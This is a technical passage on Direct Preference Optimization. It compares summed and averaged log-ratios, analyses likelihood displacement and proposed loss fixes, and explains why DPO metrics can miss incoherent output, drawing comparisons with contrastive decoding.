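The clearest evidence for a length problem in DPO comes from an experiment by Lu and colleagues. They took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was longer than the rejected one and one in which it was shorter. They trained Tülu 2 13B on each subset and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. The model scored 49.7 before training.

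| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| chosen response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| chosen response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the chosen responses were shorter than the rejected ones, DPO badly damaged the model, cutting its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO prevented most of the damage, but neither method improved on the starting model's average score. A plausible reason for the collapse is that the rejected responses in these pairs contain more tokens, so the summed gradient lowers the probability of more tokens than it raises.

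Lu and colleagues also compared SamPO with a rescaled mean, which multiplies the mean log-ratios by the average length of the two responses (12.5 tokens in the running example) to return them to the scale of a sum. The results below are for Tülu 2 13B trained on all of UltraFeedback.

| Method | Five benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
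| before training | 49.7 | 10.0 | 262 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 15.0 | 372 |
| rescaled mean | 52.4 | 14.5 | 283 |
| SamPO | 53.0 | 17.6 | 339 |

The rescaling largely removes the β problem from the comparison between DPO and the averaged version. The two score nearly the same, but the averaged version gives answers that are about a quarter shorter. The large gain that Meng and colleagues found on similar data with Mistral Base did not appear, which strengthens the suspicion that part of it came from a change in effective β.

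Lu and colleagues conclude that sampling tokens is better than averaging over them because averaging removes the variation between tokens. Their comparison does not establish this, because the two methods also differ in effective β. SamPO, the sampling method, scales the per-token mean by the shorter response's length, while the rescaled-mean method scales it by the average of the two lengths, so SamPO has the lower effective β whenever the lengths differ.

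On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SamPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 23.2 for DPO to 32.0, about the same as SimPO's 31.3, and shortened answers from 422 to 375 tokens. With Pythia 2.8B, it shortened dialogue answers from 250 to 113 tokens but lengthened Reddit summaries from 54 to 70. The largest test used about 480,000 preference pairs and a model built on Qwen1.5 72B. Human annotators accepted 78.2% of the SamPO model's responses and 72.0% of the DPO model's, averaged over reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role play.

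The tables in that paper also include "Length-normed DPO", a length penalty that Meng and colleagues call R-DPO. Despite its name, it does not average the log-ratios. It adds α · (|y_w| − |y_l|) to the margin, so pairs with a longer chosen response have less weight in training. In Meng and colleagues' four settings, it scored between 0.6 points below and 2.3 points above DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

### When to sum and when to average

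Whether to sum or average depends mainly on response lengths in the training data, so the first step is to compute the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses and the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

If the two averages are close and responses have at most a few hundred tokens, the sum is the better default for DPO. It matches the derivation, and in both experiments on such data the mean scored lower on most benchmarks. The sum is also better when the label often depends on a single fact or number and responses vary widely in length, because the mean would reduce the effect of that fact or number in longer responses.

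If chosen responses are systematically longer, length-normalised DPO and SamPO are worth testing against the sum. The most likely benefit is shorter answers of about the same quality. If chosen responses are mostly shorter, the collapse of Tülu 2 is a strong reason not to rely on the sum alone. For traces of thousands of tokens, the mean keeps the loss from saturating at ordinary values of β, although none of these studies compared it with a properly tuned sum at that length. Without a reference model, the mean is the safer choice in all cases.

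Every trial needs its own search for β. For the mean, the search can start from the best β for the sum multiplied by the median response length, and cover at least a factor of three on either side. For example, if the best β for the sum is 0.01 and the median response is 300 tokens long, the search could try 1, 3 and 10. For SamPO and the rescaled mean, it can start from the best β for the sum. Anyone who publishes a β should state which form of the loss it belongs to, since the effect of the same value can differ between forms by a factor of several hundred.

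## Reading training curves when both responses become less likely

In many DPO runs, the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely while the loss falls and the margin grows. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The loss does not prevent this, because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

In the running example, the policy's log-probabilities are −30 for the chosen response and −8 for the rejected one. If both fall by 100 nats, they become −130 and −108. The log-ratios go from +4 and +2 to −96 and −98, and the implicit rewards from 0.4 and 0.2 to −9.6 and −9.8. The margin is still 0.2, the loss is still 0.598, and reward accuracy is unchanged, although the chosen response is now about 10^43 times less likely. Of the logged metrics defined earlier, only the separate rewards and log-probabilities change.

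The log-probabilities of the two responses can also fall together without limit, but they could rise together by at most 8 nats because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.127 whether the log-ratios are +10 and −10 or −50 and −70. For length-normalised DPO, the loss stays the same when both responses shift by the same number of nats per token.

The gradient formula shows that the loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected one's down. If both fall, the cause must be that updating the model's parameters to change one text's probability also changes the probabilities of others.

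### Where the lost probability can go

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so any probability the pair loses goes to other responses. The pair can lose only a small amount. In the running example, the rejected response has a probability of about 0.0003 and the chosen one about 10^−13.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, found that the total probability of the two responses in each pair declined when they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters using DPO. They conclude that probability moves to responses outside the data. For responses of hundreds of tokens, however, this total is negligible both before and after training. Its decline matters mainly as a sign that many similar responses are probably becoming less likely too.

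The probability that both responses lose may go to better answers than either one, to paraphrases of the chosen response, or to irrelevant or harmful text. The curves for the chosen and rejected responses can look the same in all three cases.

### A reference trained on the chosen responses

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the chosen response should be expected to become less likely. Their argument starts from an identity. Over responses sampled from the reference model,

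average of β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

A KL divergence is positive unless the two models are identical, so any change to the policy makes the average implicit reward of samples from the reference model negative. In the earlier example with two possible responses, the average at β = 1 is 0.8 × (−0.295) + 0.2 × 0.705 = −0.095.

Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. If the resulting reference model closely matches the distribution of those responses, the responses behave like samples from the model, and their average implicit reward has to fall. Rafailov and colleagues compared runs with and without SFT on Reddit summaries, using Pythia 2.8B. With SFT, the rewards of both responses declined while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average reward showed little trend, and the rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

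The identity predicts the direction of the change but not its size, and it applies only to representative samples from the reference model. If both responses in each pair are such samples, it constrains only their combined average, so log-ratios of +5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one would satisfy it.

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) show how much the source of the responses matters. They trained Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems with four combinations of sources. When Baichuan2 33B supplied responses, GPT-4 picked the best or worst of eight. The table shows the 13B model's average log-probabilities per token before and after DPO, and the share of its answers that received full marks on two test sets. Before training, those shares were 6.0% and 46.3%.

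| Chosen from | Rejected from | Chosen, nats per token | Rejected, nats per token | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 33B | Baichuan2 33B | −0.918 → −0.968 | −0.939 → −0.998 | 7.9% | 52.8% |
| dataset solutions | Baichuan2 33B | −1.678 → −1.627 | −0.924 → −1.229 | 4.8% | 47.9% |
| Baichuan2 33B | Qwen 7B | −0.946 → −0.879 | −1.711 → −1.885 | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| dataset solutions | Qwen 7B | −1.747 → −1.662 | −1.711 → −1.827 | 3.2% | 39.5% |

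Both responses became less likely only in the first row, which also has the best scores. The pattern of rises and falls was the same for the 33B model. In the third row, the chosen responses also came from Baichuan2, yet they became more likely. This is consistent with the identity, because the best of eight answers is not a random sample, but the identity alone cannot predict the curve in a real run.

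### Does the rejected response dominate the gradient?

Yan and colleagues attribute the fall in both probabilities to the rejected response. They find that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) times as large as the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability. This ratio grows as training separates the two probabilities, and they conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses.

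Most of this effect comes from taking derivatives with respect to probabilities rather than log-probabilities. In the running example, the ratio is e^−22, so the chosen response's derivative is 3.6 billion times as large as the rejected response's, mainly because the chosen response is longer. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are always equal in size. The paper's appendix also finds that the gradients on individual tokens are of similar scale.

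A smaller imbalance remains because the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A chosen token at p = 0.9 therefore gets an upward push of 0.1, and a rejected token at p = 0.1 gets a downward push of 0.9, both multiplied by the same pair weight. The push on the rejected token can be many times larger, but before weighting it never exceeds 1.

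Yan and colleagues also expect better results when the probability of the rejected response falls more slowly. Only the first of the table's four rows fits this expectation. That probability fell fastest in the second row, which has the second-best scores, and more slowly in the fourth, which has the worst.

Cho and colleagues point out that the loss approaches zero as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, whatever fixed probability the chosen response has. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so in the running example the chosen response can add at most another 30 nats to the gap. Any growth beyond that has to come from the rejected response becoming less likely. The loss can therefore decrease even if the chosen response also becomes less likely, but this does not show that training will make the chosen response less likely.

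### Overlap between the two responses

An update that makes the rejected response less likely can also lower the chosen one if the two depend on the model's parameters in similar ways. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After one small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair, with learning rate η and margin u, the changes are approximately

chosen: η · β · σ(−u) · ( ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l ),

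rejected: η · β · σ(−u) · ( g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² ).

The log-probabilities of both responses fall exactly when ‖g_w‖² < g_w·g_l < ‖g_l‖². This requires the two gradients to point partly in the same direction and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. For example, if the chosen and rejected gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.7, their dot product is 1.4. The chosen response's log-probability then falls by 0.4 units and the rejected one's by 2.6. If the gradients have equal length, a pair's own update cannot make its chosen response less likely, however similar the two responses are, although updates from other pairs still can.

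*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap for Llama 3 8B after SFT, using test pairs from UltraFeedback. The product g_w·g_l was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so the part of the update that makes the rejected response less likely usually does the same to the chosen one. The chosen response becomes less likely overall only if the product exceeds ‖g_w‖², and the paper does not compare the two. Its averages imply that the product is at most about a fifth of ‖g_l‖². If g_w is about as long as g_l, the first update on a typical pair would still make the chosen response more likely.

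In one of their examples of similar responses, both answers are "Female." This pair cannot cause displacement, because its two gradients are identical and cancel. The gradients also cancel over any opening that two responses share word for word. Overlap contributes to displacement only after the responses diverge, where similar words follow slightly different contexts.

The term "likelihood displacement" comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). According to Yang and colleagues, that paper also links the effect to similarity between the two responses in a pair and proposes filtering the training data. Overlap is the most useful explanation in practice, because a developer can measure it on the pairs before training.

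### A penalty that covers only the training responses

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the objective behind the loss. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to responses in the dataset. Under that objective, probability can move to any other response without a penalty. As long as some other response has at least as high a reward, the optimal log-ratio of a response in the data is

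(r − r_max)/β − 1,

where r is its reward and r_max the highest reward outside the data. Every response in the data, chosen or rejected, then loses at least 1 nat. With β = 0.1 and a reward 0.1 below r_max, it loses 2 nats.

This again shows only that a fall in probability is compatible with the loss. The optimum of the original objective, which penalises changes to all responses, is also compatible with the loss, and at that optimum a good chosen response may become more likely.

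### How the fall develops during training

In a toy experiment, Yan and colleagues used DPO to train a small network for 500 epochs. The network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. At first, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later, the chosen responses also became less likely, and probability moved to two responses that never appeared in the preference data. Yan and colleagues trained real models for one pass over the data and reported log-probabilities only before and after training, so those results do not show whether displacement occurs in the same stages in real models.

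Pipano and colleagues followed individual responses in larger models. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries for four epochs, using LoRA, a type of adapter. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three.

This persistence is not universal, as the share was 35.57% for a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. In both runs, most of the responses that became less likely in the first epoch did so again in the second (99.99% for Llama and 93.72% for Qwen2). The difference between the runs appeared only later.

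The Llama model's summaries also got worse. GPT-4 preferred them to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The continued fall in log-probability therefore accompanied a loss of quality, but may not have caused it, since four epochs of training can harm a model in other ways.

A large fall in a response's log-probability may be concentrated in a few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) examined token log-ratios in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DPO. Most lay between −2.5 and +2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. One such token is enough to make the whole response far less likely. This helps explain how generated text can improve while the chosen responses become much less likely.

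### Changing the loss to limit the fall

The table compares the proposed remedies using the opening test. It gives each loss for the running example before and after subtracting 100 nats from both log-probabilities. In the formulas, a and b are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The test uses β = 0.1 for every loss except N-DPO, which averages over tokens and uses β = 1.

| Method | Change to the loss | Before | After |
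|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| DPO with an SFT term | adds −α · log π(y_w\|x), here α = 1 | 30.6 | 130.6 |
| DPO-Positive | subtracts λ · max(0, −βa) from the margin, here λ = 1 | 0.598 | 9.40 |
| DPO-Shift | uses a − f·b instead of a − b, here f = 0.95 | 0.594 | 0.849 |
| Bounded-DPO | replaces b with log(λe^b + 1 − λ), here λ = 0.5 | 0.573 | 9.53 |
| SquaredPO | uses a·e^(−a) − b·e^(−b) instead of a − b | 0.703 | about 0 |
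| N-DPO | averages over tokens and penalises changes in the pair's total probability, here λ = 1 | 0.88 | 28.7 |

An SFT term added to the DPO loss can easily overwhelm the preference term. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the SFT term's gradient on the chosen log-probability has a weight of 1, while DPO's has a weight of at most 0.1. Cho and colleagues trained with this combined loss for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback and found that it drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 100%, far from the reference. DPO-Positive instead adds a penalty that applies only when the model gives the chosen response a lower probability than the reference does.

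Bounded-DPO (Cho et al.) limits the rejected term by mixing the policy's probability of the rejected response with the reference model's. With λ = 0.5, making the rejected response less likely can add at most 0.69 nats to the gap, so any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more likely. Cho et al. also prove that the chosen response's probability stays at or above 1 − λ times its value under the reference model. The proof assumes a single pair whose loss falls at every step, so the guarantee does not cover every response in a large dataset.

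They tested the methods on instruction following (IFEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K) with Qwen2.5 models.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO has the best score in every column, but each result comes from a single run. With 541 IFEval prompts, each IFEval score has a standard error of about two points, which is larger than Bounded-DPO's lead over DPO.

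**DPO-Shift** multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor f below 1, so the loss rises slightly when both responses become less likely by the same amount. If both log-probabilities fall by s nats, the argument of σ falls by β(1 − f)s. With f above 1, the same change lowers the loss. Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 on Llama 3 8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text. Yan and colleagues had earlier proposed the same loss under the name Flex-DPO, with β set to 0.1 for the chosen response and 0.08 for the rejected one, which corresponds to f = 0.8. Compared with DPO, it raised the share of full-mark answers on their mathematics tests by one point or less.

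A lower f raises the probability of the chosen responses but weakens the separation between chosen and rejected responses. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings on two models. On MT-Bench, seven settings beat DPO for Llama 3 8B and three did for Qwen2 7B. The best scores were 6.74 for Llama and 7.04 for Qwen2, compared with 6.51 and 6.88 for DPO. Gains this small are unconvincing when they come from picking the best of 16 settings.

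They also report that perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5 with f = 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so this result measures displacement, not the quality of generated text. MT-Bench scores were no higher with f = 0.95 than with DPO on either model.

**Non-convex f-divergences.** Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a general f-divergence, which applies a function f to the ratio t of policy to reference probability. If f has its minimum below t = 1, as KL's does, responses in the data can become less likely at the optimum described above. Their SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, whose minimum is at t = 1. They prove that this condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

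In the table, SquaredPO's loss vanishes even though both responses become less likely. The factors e^(−a) and e^(−b) magnify negative log-ratios so much that the loss is close to zero even when the chosen response's log-ratio is only slightly higher than the rejected one's. The gradient then disappears, so training stops pushing the two responses apart. This early stop is probably a large part of why SquaredPO limits displacement. The function a·e^(−a) also peaks at a = 1, so the loss pushes a chosen response back down once it is more than e times as likely as under the reference. In the running example, SquaredPO therefore scores the rejected response, with a log-ratio of +2, higher than the chosen response, with a log-ratio of +4.

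In the Llama experiment, only 4.21% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch continued to do so under SquaredPO. Its win rate against the original model was 51.0% after four epochs, so it avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved on the original model. After one epoch, SquaredPO and DPO scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The team did not tune the hyperparameters for SquaredPO.

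**Preserving the pair's total probability.** N-DPO, which Im and colleagues presented in July 2026, adds the penalty

λ · ( log[ (p_w + p_l) / (p_ref,w + p_ref,l) ] )²,

where each p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. In the running example, the sum is 0.425 under the policy and 0.318 under the reference, so the penalty is 0.084λ. Taking 100 nats from both responses raises it to 28.7λ. The penalty grows when the total moves in either direction, but it allows probability to move from the rejected response to the chosen one. Averaging over tokens is essential, because an ordinary sum of two sequence probabilities would depend almost entirely on the more likely response.

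With DPO, the penalty kept the likelihood of chosen responses roughly stable and mainly reduced the extreme falls at single tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. But N-DPO also switches from summing to averaging, so comparing it with ordinary DPO does not isolate the penalty's effect. Their version of SimPO is a cleaner test because SimPO already averages. In that test, the penalty left the chosen likelihoods about the same and pushed the rejected ones much lower.

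### When a fall is harmless and when it is a warning

Logged rewards can make a small change look serious. In the first row of the Baichuan2 table, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 0.05 nats per token, and the model improved. Over a 300-token response, that is a drop of 15 nats, or a chosen reward of −1.5 at β = 0.1. Dividing the logged reward by β and by the response length gives the change per token, which is easier to judge.

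No fixed threshold separates harmless falls in log-probability from harmful ones. The two perplexities that Yang and colleagues report differ by about 1.4 nats per token, or more than 400 nats over 300 tokens, but their DPO models scored about one point higher on MT-Bench than the SFT models they started from.

A fall in the probability of both responses is probably harmless if it is small per token, levels off, and the generated answers are as good as before or better. A harmless fall is most likely when the policy wrote both responses, since it can produce many other answers of similar quality. A fall is a warning if it continues from epoch to epoch while the answers get worse, or if a few important tokens, such as the end-of-sequence token, account for most of it. A fall also matters more when few other answers would be acceptable, as with a refusal of a dangerous request or the correct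 result of a calculation.

The patterns below describe implicit rewards. The causes are the likeliest ones, not the only ones.

| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | falls | another model or a person wrote at least one of the responses, or an added term supports the chosen one | continue, and judge the generated text |
| falls a little, then levels off | falls further | the reference already fits the chosen responses, or the policy wrote both | usually harmless; compare answers with the SFT model's |
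| keeps falling in later epochs | falls faster | training continues after it has separated most pairs | return to an earlier checkpoint; try a lower learning rate, a larger β or a bounded loss |
| rises | rises less | the model had little SFT on similar data and is still learning the common style | run SFT first |
| falls | falls by about the same amount | the pairs are nearly identical, or updates from other pairs dominate | read the pairs and remove near-duplicates |
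| plunges within a few steps | plunges | the learning rate is too high, or the rejected term has a factor above 1 | stop and restart with a corrected setting |
| falls below the rejected reward, but only on held-out pairs | stays higher | the model is memorising its training pairs, or the two datasets label responses differently | check the labels, then train for less time |

Averages can hide falls that affect only some responses or tokens. Three measurements on held-out pairs are therefore worth recording at each checkpoint: the chosen responses' log-probability per token, the share of chosen responses that have become less likely since the previous checkpoint, and the lowest token log-ratio in each response.

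## Why a good ratio does not mean coherent text, and how to check coherence

A DPO run can show a falling loss, a growing margin and high reward accuracy while the model generates gibberish. The degenerate tulu-2-7b model, for example, kept its high reward accuracy. These metrics don't detect the problem because the ratio measures only how the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's, and because the loss never uses text that the policy generates. The labels are also the loss's only standard of good writing.

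### What cancels in the ratio

A language model's log-probability for a text depends on grammar, spelling, topic, style and much else. The log-ratio keeps only the part on which the policy and the reference model differ. Suppose both models give the verb in "The results was clear" a probability of 0.001. The mistake lowers the sentence's log-probability by 6.9 nats under both models, so it contributes nothing to the log-ratio.

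At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference, so a careful answer, an empty one and a row of random characters all have a log-ratio of zero. DPO normally starts from a model that already writes fluently, so even after training, both models assign higher probability to fluent text, and most of this effect cancels in the ratio. Fluency affects the ratio only to the extent that training makes the policy assign more or less probability to bad writing than the reference does.

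### A garbled string that beats a fluent answer

Consider two answers to the same prompt, one fluent and one garbled.

| Response | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Implicit reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fluent answer | −40 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| garbled string | −500 | −505 | +5 | 0.5 |

The garbled string has the higher implicit reward. If a dataset labelled it as the chosen response, the pair would count as correct in reward accuracy, and its loss would be 0.474, well below the starting value of 0.693. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a 62% probability that a judge would prefer the garbled string. Yet the policy would practically never generate it, because its log-probability under the policy is 460 nats lower than the fluent answer's, making it about 10^200 times less likely.

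Averaging over tokens does not help. If the garbled string has 50 tokens, its mean log-ratio is +0.1, still above the fluent answer's zero. Comparing the policy's own log-probabilities does rank the fluent answer first, but ranking accuracy is not a general measure of quality either, because it can rise while win rate falls.

A small change in the policy can produce a difference of 5 nats on text this unlikely. At 50 tokens, the garbled string averages about −10 nats per token, close to the −10.8 of a uniformly random choice from a vocabulary of 50,000. If training flattens the policy's predictions slightly, so that every token's log-probability moves 1% closer to zero, the garbled string goes from −505 to −500, while the fluent answer goes from −40 to −39.6. (Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 reduces both gains somewhat.) A positive log-ratio on very unlikely text may therefore not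 reflect a learned preference.

### The loss never uses generated text

During DPO training, the policy predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a response in the dataset. When it generates text, it continues its own output, so a bad token becomes context for every later token. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2019) found that a phrase becomes more likely each time it is repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, including randomly sampled ones, and it can turn a single repetition into an endless loop.

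A small change can therefore seriously damage the policy's output without showing up in the metrics. Suppose training moves 0.1% of the probability at every position to a token that starts a loop. The log-probability of a 500-token response in the dataset falls by 0.5 nats, which lowers its implicit reward by 0.05 at β = 0.1. If both responses in a pair have 500 tokens, the margin does not change. But about 39% of the policy's own 500-token answers would enter a loop.

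### The labels decide what training rewards

The DPO loss relies on the preference labels to determine which response to favor, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses trains the model in the opposite direction. In most current datasets, capable models wrote both responses, so both are fluent and the labels carry little information about coherence. Gibberish rarely appears as a rejected response, and nothing else in the loss penalizes it.

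In DPO, the quality of the model's writing depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) varied the quality of one response in each pair while keeping the other fixed. Better chosen responses produced better models. When the best response was always the chosen one, changing the quality of the rejected response had no consistent effect on performance.

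Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs that favour repetition and on the same pairs reversed. The pairs match about 756,000 repetitive answers with non-repetitive versions. Some DPO runs started from the base model, and others followed SFT on the kind of answer that DPO would then prefer. The repetition rate below is based on recurring three-character sequences. The last column shows the probability the model gives to repetitive test answers. These values are so high that they are presumably averaged over tokens.

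| Training | Repetition rate | Probability of repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on repetitive answers | 72% | 0.97 |
| the same, then DPO with repetitive answers chosen | 94% | 0.97 |
| SFT on non-repetitive answers | 37% | 0.92 |
| the same, then DPO with non-repetitive answers chosen | 56% | 0.60 |
| DPO from the base model, repetitive answers chosen | 40% | 0.92 |
| DPO from the base model, non-repetitive answers chosen | 43% | 0.88 |

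After SFT, DPO on pairs that favour repetition raised the repetition rate from 72% to 94%. The text got worse because the model learned the preference in the labels.

With the opposite labels, DPO made repetitive test answers much less likely, as intended, but the repetition rate in the model's own output rose from 37% to 56%. Length may explain part of the rise, because a longer text reuses more three-character sequences even if it is well written.

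In the runs from the base model, the labels had no clear effect on the repetition rate, perhaps because 60 updates of 128 pairs each covered only 1% of the data. Each figure in the table comes from a single run.

Longer training with suitable labels can remove repetition. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) reports three cases in which a deployed model repeated itself in 13–30%, 60% and 45% of outputs. DPO reduced these rates to 0%, 2% and 0%. The training ran for three epochs, at ten times the learning rate Wang and colleagues used. Each test had only 25 to 30 examples, so it could have missed a repetition rate of a few per cent.

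### The best defence: the optimum stays close to the reference

A defender of DPO could argue that the reference model protects coherence even though it cancels out of the score. At the exact optimum of the underlying objective, the policy is the reference with each response reweighted by exp(r/β), so text that is nearly impossible under the reference stays that way unless its reward is enormous. For the garbled string, with a log-probability of −505, to become as likely as the fluent answer, at −40, its reward would have to be higher by 465β. At β = 0.1 the difference is 46.5, which would mean that fewer than one judge in 10^20 preferred the fluent answer.

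This protection weakens as β falls. At β = 0.01, gibberish needs a reward lead of 4.65, which corresponds to being preferred 99% of the time. No sensible judge would prefer gibberish that often, but a reward learned from limited data could be wrong by that much on text unlike that data.

The protection also depends on how much garbled text the reference produces in total, because each garbled string is rare but there are a great many of them. Suppose they all gain 5 nats relative to fluent text. If one in a million of the reference's answers is garbled, about one in 6,700 of the optimal policy's answers will be, but if the reference's rate is one in a hundred, the optimal policy's rate rises to 60%.

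Research on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations, offers some indirect support for the defence. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that BiPO, a steering method whose loss closely resembles DPO's, struggles to produce drastic changes because its reference term keeps the preferred text near its original likelihood. One such change would be making a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge when it answers programming questions. The paper's own method has no reference term and steered Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters more effectively. But it also normalises for length and changes other parts of the loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference term.

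### Why finite pairs do not enforce this

The defence relies on an objective that covers every possible response, but the DPO loss constrains only the responses in the data. A simple construction shows how much the probabilities of other responses can still vary.

Suppose we modify a trained policy so that it answers as before 0.1% of the time and otherwise outputs one fixed garbled string that is not in the dataset. The model is now useless, but DPO's metrics don't detect the change. Every response in the data becomes a thousand times less likely, so every log-ratio falls by 6.9 nats. Because both responses in a pair fall by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change, and the loss, margins, reward accuracy and ranking accuracy stay exactly the same.

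RLHF's objective would penalise this policy heavily. If the garbled string has a log-probability of −505 under the reference, the KL divergence is about 505 nats, which at β = 0.1 subtracts about 50 units of reward. The change does not increase the DPO loss.

Gradient descent is very unlikely to find this policy, because nothing in the data points towards that string. In practice, the policy stays coherent because training starts from a coherent model, takes small steps and stops early. These safeguards come from the training procedure rather than the loss, and they can fail, as they did in the runs that degenerated at low β.

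Likelihood displacement is a less extreme version of the same problem. In a toy example by Cho and colleagues, DPO drove the probabilities of both responses towards zero, so almost all the probability ended up on other responses.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes research on the squeezing effect, in which DPO may take probability from nearly all alternatives and concentrate it on the one that was already most likely. A model's most likely continuation is often dull or repetitive, so squeezing could push the policy towards repeating itself.

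### Contrastive decoding needs a separate constraint

Evidence from outside DPO shows what happens when someone generates text by maximising a log-ratio. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compared the predictions of a large "expert" model with those of a small "amateur" from the same family. Small models repeat themselves and lose the topic more often, so subtracting the amateur's log-probability should favour what the expert does better. The score of a candidate token is

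log p_expert(token) − log p_amateur(token).

Used alone, this score can rank a nonsensical token too high or a correct one too low. In one example, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. It made no sense in context, but its score of 10.6 was the highest of all. In another, the tokeniser had split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". Both models gave the correct token "orn" a probability of almost 0.99 after "unic", so its score was only 0.0006, far below the scores of bad continuations.

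Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility constraint. A token is eligible only if

p_expert(token) ≥ α · (the highest probability the expert gives to any token),

with α = 0.1 in their experiments. If the expert's favourite token has a probability of 0.6, only tokens with at least 0.06 remain. After "unic", only "orn" remains, so the ratio no longer matters.

The next table shows results for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95%. Diversity is close to 1 when the text rarely repeats a sequence of two to four words. MAUVE, which has a maximum of 1, measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing. The last column shows how similar the numerical representations of the prompt and its continuation are, a rough measure of whether the text stays on topic.

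| Decoding method | Diversity | MAUVE | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| most likely token at each step | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| contrastive decoding | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| contrastive decoding without the constraint | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Contrastive decoding had the best MAUVE and similarity scores when it used the constraint. Removing the constraint but keeping the same ratio produced gibberish and raised perplexity from 18 to about 200,000.

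Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) give one theoretical reason why a probability cut-off helps. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, they prove that discarding tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero true probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still includes the constraint in the method and warns that α needs tuning.

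Contrastive decoding searches for text with a high ratio, while a DPO model samples from the policy itself, so the DPO model should be much less likely to output a string like "NetMessage". The failure is still directly relevant to anyone who selects text by its ratio or treats a high ratio as a sign of quality.

### Why a high probability is not enough either

Requiring a minimum log-probability under the policy would exclude the garbled string. But log-probability alone is a poor measure of quality, because the most likely text is often bad. Li and colleagues compared three kinds of text on Wikipedia prompts, using both scores.

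| Text | Log-probability per token | Contrastive score per token |
|---|---|---|
| repetitive text | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| sampled from the model | −2.93 | 0.59 |
| written by people | −3.20 | 0.62 |

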